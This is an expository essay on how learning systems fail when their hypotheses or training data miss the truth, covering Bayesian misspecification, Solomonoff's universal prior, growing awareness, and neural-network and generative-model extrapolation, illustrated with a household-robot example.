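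The learner's arithmetic is correct. The odds measure how much better 0.3 fits than 0.8, but not how well 0.3 fits on its own. A separate check would reveal the problem. If the probability of heads were 0.3, the chance of 50 or more heads in 100 tosses would be about 1 in 45,000. Bayes' rule doesn't include that check, so somebody has to add it.

Sometimes the posterior never settles. Esponda and Pouzo repeat an example of Berk's in which the coin is fair and the two hypotheses are that heads has probability 0.25 or 0.75, which are equally far from the truth. Each tail multiplies the odds on 0.25 by three, and each head divides them by three. A run of 100 tosses with 55 tails is ordinary, and it turns even odds into odds of 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, on 0.25. Later tosses will produce equally extreme odds on 0.75, and the odds will keep swinging between the two.

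The coin model is easy to repair by allowing every probability of heads from 0 to 1. With a uniform prior, a learner that sees 50 heads in 100 tosses then predicts heads next time with probability 51/102, or one half. Misspecification is harder to fix in real problems. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, warns that nobody can rule it out even in some very complex models, and that more data generally don't cure it. Misspecification can also make error bars unreliable, because the width of the posterior depends on the model's assumptions. An interval that should contain the best-fitting value 95% of the time may do so much less often.

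"Best-fitting" also means best on the data that arrived, so the household robot's posterior can narrow around a line that suits only light boxes.

This gets worse when the learner's own actions determine what it sees. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. The seller assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but doesn't consider the correct line. While the seller charges 2, the best-fitting line implies sales of 10 at the high price, for a revenue of 100, so the seller switches. While the seller charges 10, every best-fitting line makes the low price look better, so the seller switches back, and never settles on the better price.

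### The coin lands on its edge

On the next toss, the coin lands on its edge. Both of the learner's hypotheses give this outcome probability zero, so the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule are both zero and the posterior is undefined.

The learner's hypotheses were already wrong before the coin landed on its edge, but "heads" and "tails" covered everything that had happened. The rule always gave an answer, and the learner could be fixed by adding a hypothesis with a different probability of heads. That doesn't work for the edge. Somebody has to add "edge" to the list of outcomes and give it a probability under every hypothesis. The learner's 800,000-to-1 odds contain no information about what those probabilities should be.

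In practice a programmer will keep the program from crashing, perhaps by discarding the toss or recording it as whichever face is more visible. This hides a problem that an undefined result would at least make noticeable. The learner continues with no sign that anything unusual happened, much as the household robot treats a mirror as an open passage.

Another precaution is to include an outcome called "other" from the beginning, with a probability of one in a million under each hypothesis. The rule then stays defined, but since both hypotheses give "other" the same probability, seeing it doesn't change the probability of either hypothesis. Prijatelj and colleagues' "?" symbol has the same weakness.

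### When the best hypothesis loses

Berk's theorem is somewhat reassuring, because the closest available hypothesis may still be useful. But Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that a learner can fail to reach such a hypothesis even in an ordinary curve-fitting problem.

A fair coin toss determined how each data point was generated. On heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1 and y was noise around zero. On tails, x and y were exactly zero. The best prediction of y was always zero, so the right curve was a flat line. The learner could choose among polynomials of increasing degree, including the flat line, which had substantial prior probability. Its only false assumption was that the noise was equally large everywhere, when the points generated on tails had none.

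With 100 data points, the posterior favoured wiggly curves that predicted badly, even though those noiseless points lie exactly on the right curve and so should be harmless. In the main experiments, which used many independent input variables instead of powers of x, the posterior moved to increasingly complex models as the amount of data grew.

A Bayesian learner predicts with a weighted average of its hypotheses. When complicated curves agree at zero and disagree elsewhere, their average gives a narrow range of predictions at zero and a wide range elsewhere, which imitates the real pattern of noise. Bayes' rule favors this average because it assigns the data more probability than any single hypothesis in the class can. But each curve in the mixture still predicts y poorly. This is not a problem if the only goal is to assign high probability to the data, as Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge.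 They also say that whether similar failures occur with real-world data needs further study.

Their repair is to raise P(data | h) to a power η, the learning rate. At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the learner ignores the data. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η by testing how well hypotheses drawn from the posterior at each stage predict the next data point. In the polynomial example, it chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted very well. When the model was correct, it predicted almost as well as ordinary Bayes.

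A lower learning rate makes the learner more cautious but does not add a missing hypothesis. With η = 0.4, the coin learner's expected log-odds in favour of 0.3 after 100 tosses fall from 13.6 to 5.4, which is still about 230 to 1. More generally, *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) shows that if the ordinary and slowed-down posteriors both settle, they settle on the same hypotheses. Choosing η is also difficult. Jewson notes that a single rate can't in general correct the error bars for every parameter at once, and *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that one recently proposed method for choosing η cannot distinguish between rates in some of the simplest models.

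### A prior over every program

If the trouble comes from leaving hypotheses out, the obvious response is to include them all, and Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to do this in 1964. He represented all observations as a string of bits and took as hypotheses all the programs that could print such a string. A program of length ℓ bits gets weight 2^(−ℓ), so a 20-bit program gets about one in a million and a 30-bit program about one in a billion. The prior probability of a string is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it, not counting programs that only add unneeded bits to the end of a shorter one. This is roughly the chance that a universal computer fed random bits would print that string.

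The class covers every computable pattern, including random processes whose probabilities a program can calculate. It includes models of reflections, jaywalkers and carpet friction. Marcus Hutter gives the main guarantee in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007). If the shortest program for the true process has K bits, the learner's expected prediction error, summed over the whole future, is at most K × ln 2. For a 1,000-bit process, this bound is about 693, which is finite but large for a robot.

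Unlike some simpler priors, Solomonoff's universal prior also lets evidence support a general law. With a uniform prior over the proportion of ravens that are black, a learner that has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, gives only about a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will all be black. It gives probability zero to the law that every raven is black, and no amount of evidence can raise that. The universal prior gives the law a positive probability at the start, so seeing black ravens can raise it.

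Part of the guarantee still holds when the truth is outside the class. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that a Bayesian learner's total loss can exceed that of any hypothesis h by at most ln(1/P(h)), whatever the data. The coin learner gave 0.3 a prior of one half, so its total loss is never more than 0.69 nats greater than if it had used 0.3 all along. This bound covers only predictions of the data. The learner's probabilities may still be badly calibrated, and its conclusions about hidden variables and causes may be wrong.

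Because the class is so large, nobody can compute the prior. That would require knowing which programs will eventually print a given string, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine this. Running every program for longer and longer gives an estimate that rises towards the right value. But Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, notes that the prior is not "estimable", which means that no program can calculate it to a precision chosen in advance.

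*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that computable approximations to Solomonoff prediction can lose the guarantee that learners using different programming languages converge as data accumulate. This convergence is the usual defence against the objection that predictions depend on the choice of language. The length of a program varies with the language, and in a sufficiently strange one, the shortest program that prints ten zeros goes on to print ones. Defenders therefore can't have both guaranteed convergence and a method that someone could run.

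A simpler argument also shows that no runnable method covers everything. Given any computable predictor, a short program can repeatedly run it and print the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor keeps getting it wrong forever. Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a universal inductive logic.

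Even the universal prior leaves out some environments that an agent using it could face. Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that uses the prior to plan its actions, and working out its choices is harder than computing any environment in its class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing another AIXI is therefore not among AIXI's hypotheses. Similarly, a learner that weighs every model a computer can run in a second will itself need more than a second, so its class excludes any world containing that learner.

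Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied a version of AIXI that applies the universal prior to its own actions as well as its observations. They proved that even if the environment only repeats the agent's last action, for some sequences of actions the agent never reliably learns this. These sequences are worst cases, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever produce one. A technical correction to the prior restores learning in deterministic environments.

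A class can include its own learners. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best Bayesian responses to the class itself. They use a "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device, and that answers at random where a definite answer would contradict itself. This solves the logical problem, but a practical one remains because a program can only approach the oracle's answers through successive guesses, with no way to tell how close they are.

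Solomonoff's method also requires someone to decide how to encode observations as bits. If the person recording coin tosses writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, a coin that lands on its edge has no code, and even a prior over all programs cannot supply one.

### Categories added as data arrive

A more practical approach lets the number of categories grow. The usual tool is the Dirichlet process, which Thomas Ferguson introduced in 1973. After n objects, of which nₖ belong to category k, the next object belongs to category k with probability nₖ/(n + α) and to a new category with probability α/(n + α). A larger α, which is chosen beforehand, makes new categories more likely.

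Suppose the household robot uses α = 1 and has seen 50 boxes, 30 pieces of furniture and 19 people. It gives the next object a 50% chance of being a box, 30% of being furniture, 19% of being a person and 1% of being something new. Once the robot has measured the object, it combines these probabilities with how well the measurements fit each existing category and a typical new one. With α = 1, the expected number of categories is about 5 after 100 objects and about 10 after 10,000.

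A Dirichlet process mixture removes the need to fix the number of categories in advance, and it gives no object probability zero merely for being unfamiliar. But before the robot looks at the next object, the probability that it belongs to a new category depends only on n, the number of objects seen so far, and α, the concentration parameter. Moving the robot to a new house full of unfamiliar objects therefore doesn't raise that probability. The method is also unreliable for counting categories. Jeffrey Miller and Matthew Harrison showed in 2013 that with α fixed, the posterior may not settle on the right number even with unlimited data. If the assumed shape of a category is wrong, the model tends to split one real category into several.

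The more basic limit is that the Dirichlet process can only form new categories from measurements chosen in advance. If the robot records size, shape, position and speed, it can put its reflection in a mirror into a new cluster, such as robot-shaped objects that approach when it approaches. It would still place the reflection in a stretch of hallway that doesn't exist.

### Small worlds and growing awareness

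Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) is the classic account of Bayesian decision-making, did not think people could plan for everything. In his best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is holding a sixth that may be rotten. The possible states are "good" and "rotten", and the cook can break the egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage called such a simplified problem a small world. (*Learning in a Small/Big World* uses the phrase in a different sense.) Savage thought it absurd to apply the theory to one's whole life at once. He admitted he had no general criterion for choosing a small world, and said the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

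Within a small world, the theory assumes that the list of acts and consequences is complete, so learning means ruling out states. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) describes the opposite process, in which the list grows. In the paper, each state specifies what every act would lead to, so two acts and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine, and discovering a third act instead raises it to eight.

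People can also know about an act and a consequence before they discover that the two are linked. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They knew about the bowls and about yellow fever, but not that the mosquitoes breeding in the bowls carried the disease.

In the earlier example of rain, snow and hail, the old possibilities kept their proportions when a new one was added. Karni and Vierø derive this rule from assumptions about consistent choice. The rule means that a learner doesn't have to start again after every surprise. If the coin learner now gives landing on the edge a probability δ, its probability of heads falls from 0.3 to 0.3 × (1 − δ), and its probability of tails falls by the same factor.

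The rule does not determine δ. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) shows that if the results of different acts are statistically independent, the learner can work out all the new probabilities once it knows those of the newly discovered results. Those probabilities, like the error rate ε in a safety proof, have to come from somewhere else. The rule also preserves old mistakes. In the coin example, it would keep the odds of 800,000 to 1 for a false hypothesis.

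The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that rationality does not generally require keeping the old proportions. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner, who was supposed to be working late, enter a close friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party. This new possibility changes the proportion between two old ones, because an affair now looks less likely relative to an ordinary friendship. The objection seems right, and it also applies to machines. When a robot's designers add reflections to its model, they should also reconsider the earlier images that the robot interpreted as open passages. Steele and Stefánsson don't offer a replacement formula, and their argument gives reason to think that no general one exists.

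A learner might instead prepare for discoveries it cannot describe. Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that scientists reserve some probability for a "catch-all" hypothesis that the truth is something nobody has thought of. Wesley Salmon objected that nobody can say how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true, and Bayes' rule requires that number.

For the coin, a rough answer works well. Suppose the learner reserves a probability of 0.001 for the catch-all and treats all sequences of heads and tails as equally likely under it. The catch-all will then overtake 0.3 after about 70 tosses on average, which gives the learner a good warning. The same approach fails with a camera, because if the catch-all treats all possible images as equally likely, nearly all of its probability goes to images that look like static. The false hypothesis of an open passage fits the image of the mirror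 far better than the catch-all does, so the catch-all remains improbable and the robot keeps driving.

Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who assign a probability to discovering some unknown consequence and a value to how good or bad it would be. This can justify caution without any description of the surprise, though both numbers are still the decision-maker's own judgments. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that such numbers could come from experience, because people learn which kinds of situation tend to surprise them. A robot could similarly record which situations surprised it, and assign a higher probability to surprises in its first week in a new house than in its second year in a familiar one.

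## Supervised models as function approximators

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every hypothesis in its class. In most machine-learning systems today, training instead selects one function from a very large class and discards the rest. That function works very well on inputs that resemble the training examples, but the training data do little to determine its output on other inputs.

### Fitting a function to examples

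A supervised model is a function f(x, θ) with an input x and adjustable parameters θ. A loss ℓ measures how bad an output is, for instance by squaring its distance from the correct answer y. Ideally, training would minimise the expected risk, which is the average loss over the distribution P that produces the data:

R(θ) = ∫ ℓ(f(x, θ), y(x)) dP(x)

Nobody knows P. As Guo, He and Morel (2026) explain in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, training therefore minimises the empirical risk, the average loss over the N examples at hand:

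R_N(θ) = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(f(xₙ, θ), yₙ)

This is empirical risk minimisation. Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes θ by a small step in the direction that reduces R_N fastest. Errors in a region with zero probability under P, however large, do not affect the value of either formula.

The usual reason for choosing neural networks is that they are flexible. A network with one hidden layer of k units computes

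g(x) = c₁σ(a₁·x + b₁) + … + c_kσ(a_k·x + b_k)

where σ is a fixed "activation function" and the a, b and c are parameters. The universal approximation theorem states that if σ is continuous and not a polynomial, then for every continuous function f, every compact set K and every tolerance ε > 0, there is some number of units and some choice of parameters for which

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K.

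Here, "compact" means closed and bounded, like the loads from 0 to 10 kilograms on which the household robot trained.

This theorem guarantees that good parameters exist, not that gradient descent will find them, so it does not prove that a large enough network can learn anything, as people sometimes claim. Guo and colleagues similarly note that such theorems concern what networks can represent, not why they generalise from a finite number of examples. The theorem also implies nothing about how a network behaves outside K. A network could match the robot's stopping distance to within a millimetre for every load up to 10 kilograms and be off by half a metre at 30 kilograms.

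### Two laws that agree on the data

Suppose the robot's stopping distance is either linear in load throughout or stops being linear at 15 kilograms, when the chassis starts to press on the carpet. The two laws are identical up to 10 kilograms, so no number of test stops in that range can show which is correct.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a version of this for laws that only nearly agree. Let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) difference between two laws on the training window, s the standard deviation of the measurement noise and n the number of examples. Whatever method someone uses to choose between the laws, under at least one of them it will choose correctly with a probability of at most

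Φ(√n × ε / 2s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals one half at zero. If the laws differ by a millimetre and the noise is two centimetres, 100 stops give a limit of Φ(0.25), or about 60%, which is little better than tossing a coin. The limit also applies to cross-validation, the standard practice of testing candidates on held-back data, because the held-back data come from the same window.

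With 10,000 stops the limit rises to 99%, so for laws that differ at all inside the window, the result matters only when the noise is large compared with the difference. Collecting data from outside the window is a remedy that needs far fewer measurements. In one experiment, Aguilar and colleagues compared four ways of representing the input of a sine function. They identified the right one in 81.3% of 300 trials with cross-validation, and in every trial with a test on data from just beyond the edge of the window. The robot's engineers would likewise learn more about the carpet from a few stops at 20 kilograms than from thousands below 10.

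This result is easy to confuse with the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Wolpert considered a world in which every way of labelling the unseen inputs is equally likely. If two unseen inputs can each have the label 0 or 1, there are four possible labellings, and any pair of guesses gets one label right on average. Every learning method, even a deliberately perverse one, therefore does equally well on average on unseen inputs. The usual reply is that the real world is more regular, since similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. That is a good reply to Wolpert, but it doesn't help the robot's engineers choose between their two known laws, because both are regular. The engineers can settle the choice with data from beyond the window, whereas in Wolpert's world data about some inputs give no information about the others.

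When the training data do not determine how the function continues beyond them, the method's inductive bias does. This bias comes from the architecture, the activation function, the input encoding, any earlier training and the optimiser. Guo and colleagues, extending a result by Pedro Domingos, describe one way this bias operates. The prediction of a network trained by gradient descent is approximately its output before training plus a weighted sum of corrections from the training examples. An example gets more weight if adjusting the parameters would change the network's outputs for that example and for the new input in similar ways. Inputs that are far apart can therefore count as similar, depending on the network as well as the data.

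### A sine wave outside its window

Aguilar and colleagues show how much the bias matters with a simple target, y = sin(x). They trained a network with five hidden layers of 256 units on noiseless data with x from −π to π, then tested it from π to 3π. One version received x itself, and the other received the pair (sin x, cos x). They also tried two pre-trained models without further training: TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of numbers, and TimesFM, which forecasts time series.

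| Model | Input | Error inside the window | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Plain network | sin x, cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | sin x, cos x | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | x | – | 8.9% |
| TimesFM | sin x, cos x | – | 1.0% |

The errors are percentages of the target's average size, so a model that always predicted zero would have an error of 100%. Outside the window, the plain network and TabPFN have errors above 100% when they receive x.

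The pair (sin x, cos x) is a point on a circle. As x goes from π to 3π, the point retraces the circle it covered during training, so extrapolation in x becomes interpolation on the circle. The success is hardly surprising, since someone had to know the period and one of the two features is the answer itself. More importantly, both versions of the network had the same error inside the training window, so an engineer could not have told from the training results which to trust.

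TimesFM did much better than the other models on the raw input, probably because many of the series in its earlier training repeat themselves. But the same bias can mislead it. Aguilar and colleagues also used data from a polynomial,

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

which stays within 0.007 of the sine throughout the window. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. TimesFM continued this series as a sine wave too, which gave it an error of 99.8%. SINDy, a method that looks for short formulas, had the opposite bias when it received x and could build only polynomials. It continued the polynomial perfectly and had an error of more than 9,999% on the sine. In practice, TimesFM's bias is the more useful one, since few things that look like a wave are really polynomials of degree nine, but that is a fact about the world that the training window doesn't contain.

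The 60% type of limit doesn't strictly apply to this example, because without noise a perfect analyst could tell the two functions apart. But the plain network's error inside the window is about as large as the difference between the functions.

### How a network continues beyond its data

The most studied activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z). Each unit's output is constant on one side of a bend and slopes on the other, so a network of ReLUs computes a function made of straight pieces joined at bends, or flat pieces joined at creases if there are several inputs. The function has finitely many pieces, so the outermost ones extend forever.

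*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra et al., 2026) illustrates the consequences with a network trained on y = x² for x from −3 to 3. The curve's slope at 3 is 6, so beyond that point the network continues along roughly 6x − 9. At x = 6 this gives 27 instead of 36, and at x = 30 it gives 171 instead of 900. More examples from the same range reduce the error inside it, but the network is still straight beyond its last bend. For a network of twelve units, increasing the number of examples from 5 to 150 reduced the error inside the range from 0.399 to 0.052. The number of bends rose only from ten to twelve, so most of the improvement came from placing them better.

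A network with finitely many pieces must eventually become straight, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that this happens quickly. Their theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network in an idealised limit, with infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps. Along any line outwards from the origin, the network's slope approaches a constant, and the gap between them shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. Ordinary networks of various depths and widths behaved the same way. Outside the training range, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in their predictions along each direction, and the networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets.

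Networks with other activation functions continue differently beyond the data. The sigmoid and tanh functions level off, and Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that networks built from them approach a constant exponentially fast. The levelling off can happen beyond the edge of the data. In the x² example, the sigmoid network kept rising past 9, the value at the edge, and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, again produces roughly straight lines. The GELU network returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000.

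Networks extrapolate well when their activation matches the target function. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network whose units square their inputs extrapolates quadratics correctly, but a four-layer one doesn't, because stacking the layers produces higher powers. No choice seems to suit every target. Dakhmouche and Gorji combined sigmoid networks of different depths, which reduced the mean squared error outside the training window from 1.172 to 0.082 for a sine but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 for a tanh.

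Rocha and colleagues apply the claim that errors grow without bound only to networks that output an unrestricted number and don't rescale their internal signals. A classifier outputs probabilities, which cannot grow without bound, but it can still be confidently wrong.

### When extrapolation works

A bias towards straight lines is right when the true function is linear. Xu and colleagues prove that, in the same idealised limit, a ReLU network learns a linear target correctly everywhere, however far from the data, if it has enough examples and they cover every direction from the origin. If braking force is constant, a network can therefore predict the robot's stopping distances for loads far above 10 kilograms. But the condition about directions is a serious restriction, because it fails if one input never varies in training or if some combinations of inputs are missing. Xu and colleagues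 give the example of a picture collection in which camels appear only in deserts. The household robot has the same problem with a heavy box on a rug.

The target function may also have bends, as long as the training data include all of them. Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network recovers |x| almost perfectly when trained on an interval that contains zero. Such a network could also represent a sawtooth function with fifty teeth, but if the training data included only three of them, it would not reproduce the other forty-seven.

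Designers can go further and build the difficult part of a problem into the network. For example, an algorithm can find the shortest route to a town by repeatedly taking each neighbouring town, adding the length of the connecting road to that neighbour's best distance so far, and keeping the smallest total. If the architecture itself takes the minimum, the trained part only has to learn addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues found that such networks handle larger maps and longer roads than those in training. Networks that sum the neighbours' contributions instead of taking the minimum learn the training maps about as well but extrapolate badly.

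Changing the inputs can also improve a model's performance on unfamiliar data, even for images. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to recognise tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals. On slides from those hospitals, it ranked a tumour above healthy tissue 99.8% of the time. At another hospital, which stained its slides differently, this fell to 75.4%. Converting every slide to the same stain colours, using a physical model of how dyes absorb light, raised it to 98.4%. An arbitrary recolouring lowered it to 63.1%.

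Building a symmetry into a network helps it generalise only along that symmetry. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on a target that varies as 1/r², where r is the distance from a centre, and gave them r but not the angle. The networks' error was 0.049 on familiar inputs and 0.046 at angles absent from training. At unfamiliar distances it was 4.88, about twice the error of networks without the symmetry.

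Even the right features may not be enough. The functions x² and 4^(x−1) agree at x = 1 and x = 2 and are close in between, but at x = 10 the first is 100 and the second is 262,144. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on noisy values of x² between 1 and 2. Taking logarithms of both x and y turns x² into a straight line, and linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2% between 2 and 10. A neural network trained on the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%, because its predictions departed from the straight line. Taking the logarithm of y alone makes the exponential a straight line, but with x² it gave linear regression an error of more than 9,999%.

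Another of their tests used periodic targets. Features whose frequency was 10% too low gave a slightly smaller error than the correct features inside the window, but about thirty times the error outside it. The number of examples needed grew roughly as 4 to the power of the number of inputs, or about 65,000 for eight inputs.

All these successes depend on specific knowledge of the target. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) show in *Into the Danger Zone* that a more general assumption can suffice. They study holomorphic functions, which extend smoothly to complex numbers and equal a power series near every point. The solutions of many equations in physics and engineering depend on their parameters in this way. The training inputs lie between −1 and 1 in every variable, while the test inputs can lie anywhere in a larger box, from −ω to ω. Apart from noise and logarithmic factors, the worst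 error in the larger box shrinks in proportion to m^(1−1/p), where m is the number of examples and p is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how smooth the function is. With p = ½, doubling the data roughly halves the error.

The price is a condition on how far the box may extend. If B measures how sensitive the function is to all its variables together, then

(ζ^(2/p−1) − 1) × B, with ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1),

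must stay below a fixed budget. For p = ½, this expression is 2.8 × B for a box 10% wider than the training data and 51 × B for a box twice as wide. Doubling the range is therefore possible only for functions about eighteen times less sensitive than those that allow a 10% extension. If the sensitivity is concentrated in a few variables, the others can range much further.

The theorem for neural networks concerns the best fit within a family of tanh networks built to imitate polynomials, so it doesn't guarantee what gradient descent will do in an ordinary network. Adcock and colleagues tested an ordinary network on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. Its error outside the training range kept falling as the data increased, though more slowly than the error inside.

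This is compatible with the point Aguilar and colleagues stress, that assuming more smoothness does not separate the sine from its polynomial double, because Adcock and colleagues assume more than smoothness. They also limit the size of their functions, including outside the training box. Knowing that the target never exceeds 1 between π and 3π would be enough to exclude a polynomial that reaches 796. The data alone still don't determine how the function continues, but the extra assumption can be much weaker than a formula.

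### Does extrapolation require the true mechanism?

Rocha and colleagues take the stricter view that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if what it computes is "structurally equivalent" to the mechanism that generated the data. The model's parts and operations must correspond to those of the mechanism and preserve its relations for every admissible input. For y = x², a program that multiplies x by itself meets this condition, apart from rounding, but a series of straight line segments does not, however closely it fits.

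The requirement applies to what the system runs when it makes a prediction, not to the method used to find it. Differentiable inductive logic programming, for example, meets the requirement because it uses gradient descent to search for a logical program, then discards the network and runs the program. When trained on the integers from 0 to 6, it found a program that worked for integers of any size.

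The claim explains why ReLU networks succeed on |x| and fail on x², and why networks with a built-in symmetry fail when the input changes in a way the symmetry doesn't cover. It also explains why small errors become serious in long calculations. If each of twenty steps doubles the error it receives and adds 0.0001, the final error can reach about 105, whereas exact steps would introduce no error to double.

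Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is not a theorem. If "generalises" means giving exactly the right answer at any distance from the data, then a model that generalises must compute the right function, almost by definition. Even then, it may not need the same parts to compute it. A program that adds up the first n odd numbers gets n² right for every n without multiplying anything.

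The claim is too strong if "generalises" means being accurate enough to be useful. The polynomials and networks of Adcock and colleagues generally do not match their targets exactly, but with enough data their error becomes arbitrarily small throughout a larger box. Rocha and colleagues list several findings that would refute their claim. One is that performance outside the training distribution keeps improving with data for a mechanism the model cannot represent exactly. The new theory appears to show this for suitably smooth functions. Rocha and colleagues could answer that the error never reaches zero and that the guarantee ends at the edge of the box. Both points are correct, but a household robot needs its stopping distance at 30 kilograms only to within a few centimetres, and it does not need an exact figure at three tonnes.

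Their observation about where the successes come from holds up better. In most of them a person supplied the structure: the period of the wave, the minimum in the route-finder, the physics of the dyes. That person is in much the same position as someone who writes a world model by hand, though they write down far less, and the model extrapolates only in the respects they thought of. TimesFM is a partial exception, since it seems to have learned its bias towards repetition from data. But it has that bias only because its earlier training covered many other series.

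### Points outside the convex hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that, under a common definition, almost every input lies beyond the training data. By this definition, a model interpolates when a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs and extrapolates when it lies outside. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them all, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board.

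A point lies outside the convex hull of the training data if it is more extreme than every training point in at least one direction. In thousands of dimensions there are so many directions that nearly every new point lies outside. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, as d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. For d = 100 this threshold is about 11 trillion points. By comparison, the CIFAR collection of small colour images has 50,000 training images, each made up of 3,072 numbers.

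Others had noticed parts of this before. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its boundary, so even test data from the training distribution require extrapolation in this sense. According to *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020), checking whether a new point lies in the hull is useless when there are more dimensions than examples, because the hull then has no volume and almost never contains the point.

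The problem remains inside a trained network, even though the network converts each image into a shorter list of features. Balestriero and colleagues tested a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they used 10 of its 512 features, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. This fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. They conclude that modern models are always extrapolating and often do it very well, so membership of the hull is a poor guide to performance.

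Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that those features contain far fewer independent quantities than there are features. He compressed the last hidden layer of several small image classifiers from 128 numbers to 8 or even 4, and they classified about as accurately as before. In the compressed space, most test images were inside the hull. This doesn't fully settle the question, because compression can move points inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had shown that when standard methods reduce a high-dimensional cube to two dimensions, some corners land inside the hull of the others, although none did in the original space.

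Bonnasse-Gahot also found, more usefully, that an input's closeness to the training examples predicts accuracy better than whether it lies inside their convex hull. This makes sense for photographs, because an equal blend of a training picture of a dog and one of a lorry lies inside the hull but resembles neither, while a new, ordinary picture of a dog almost certainly lies outside it.

Balestriero and colleagues are therefore right that the hull is a bad definition of extrapolation for images, and that "neural networks only interpolate" is false if it refers to the hull. But the argument about the robot's two laws is about regions where the training distribution puts no examples. New dog pictures from the same source as the training pictures are not in such a region, and the usual guarantees about average error apply to them whether or not they lie inside the hull. A 30-kilogram load is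 in such a region. The values of x from π to 3π are too if the model receives x as a plain number, but not if it receives x as a point on a circle. Whether an input is beyond the data therefore depends partly on how somebody chose to represent it.

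## Generative models as function approximators

The networks in the previous section approximate a function from inputs to outputs, whereas generative models approximate the distribution of the data. Companies now use video generators as simulators in which robots and driverless cars can practise. Such a generator is a world model, because it predicts what a camera will show after each action. Like the earlier networks, it is trained by fitting a flexible function to a finite set of examples, and the data alone do not determine its behaviour beyond them.

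### What maximum likelihood leaves open

Engineers train most generative models by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters θ that make the training examples most probable. In practice they minimise the average negative log-likelihood,

−(1/N) × Σ ln p_θ(xₙ)

where p_θ(x) is the probability that the model gives to example x. As the number of examples from a distribution q grows, this average approaches

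H(q) + KL(q, p_θ)

The first term, the entropy of the data, does not depend on θ. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model. The target of maximum likelihood is therefore the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth, which is also the one Berk's Bayesian learner settles on.

Each term in the divergence, q(x) × ln(q(x)/p_θ(x)), is weighted by q(x), so an outcome that never occurs adds nothing to the sum, whatever probability the model gives it. Training discourages such outcomes only indirectly, because probabilities must add up to one and any probability given to them leaves less for outcomes that do occur. This penalty is weak and indiscriminate. If a video generator gives 1% of its probability to scenes in which furniture passes through walls, its loss rises by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per video. It would rise by the same amount if the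 1% went to any other scenes that never occur.

Leaving out something real can raise the loss far more. If an event makes up a thousandth of the data and the model gives it a thousandth of its true probability, the loss rises by about 0.007 nats. If the model gives the event a probability of zero, the loss is infinite. Maximum likelihood therefore favours models that spread their probability widely and sometimes produce things that never happen.

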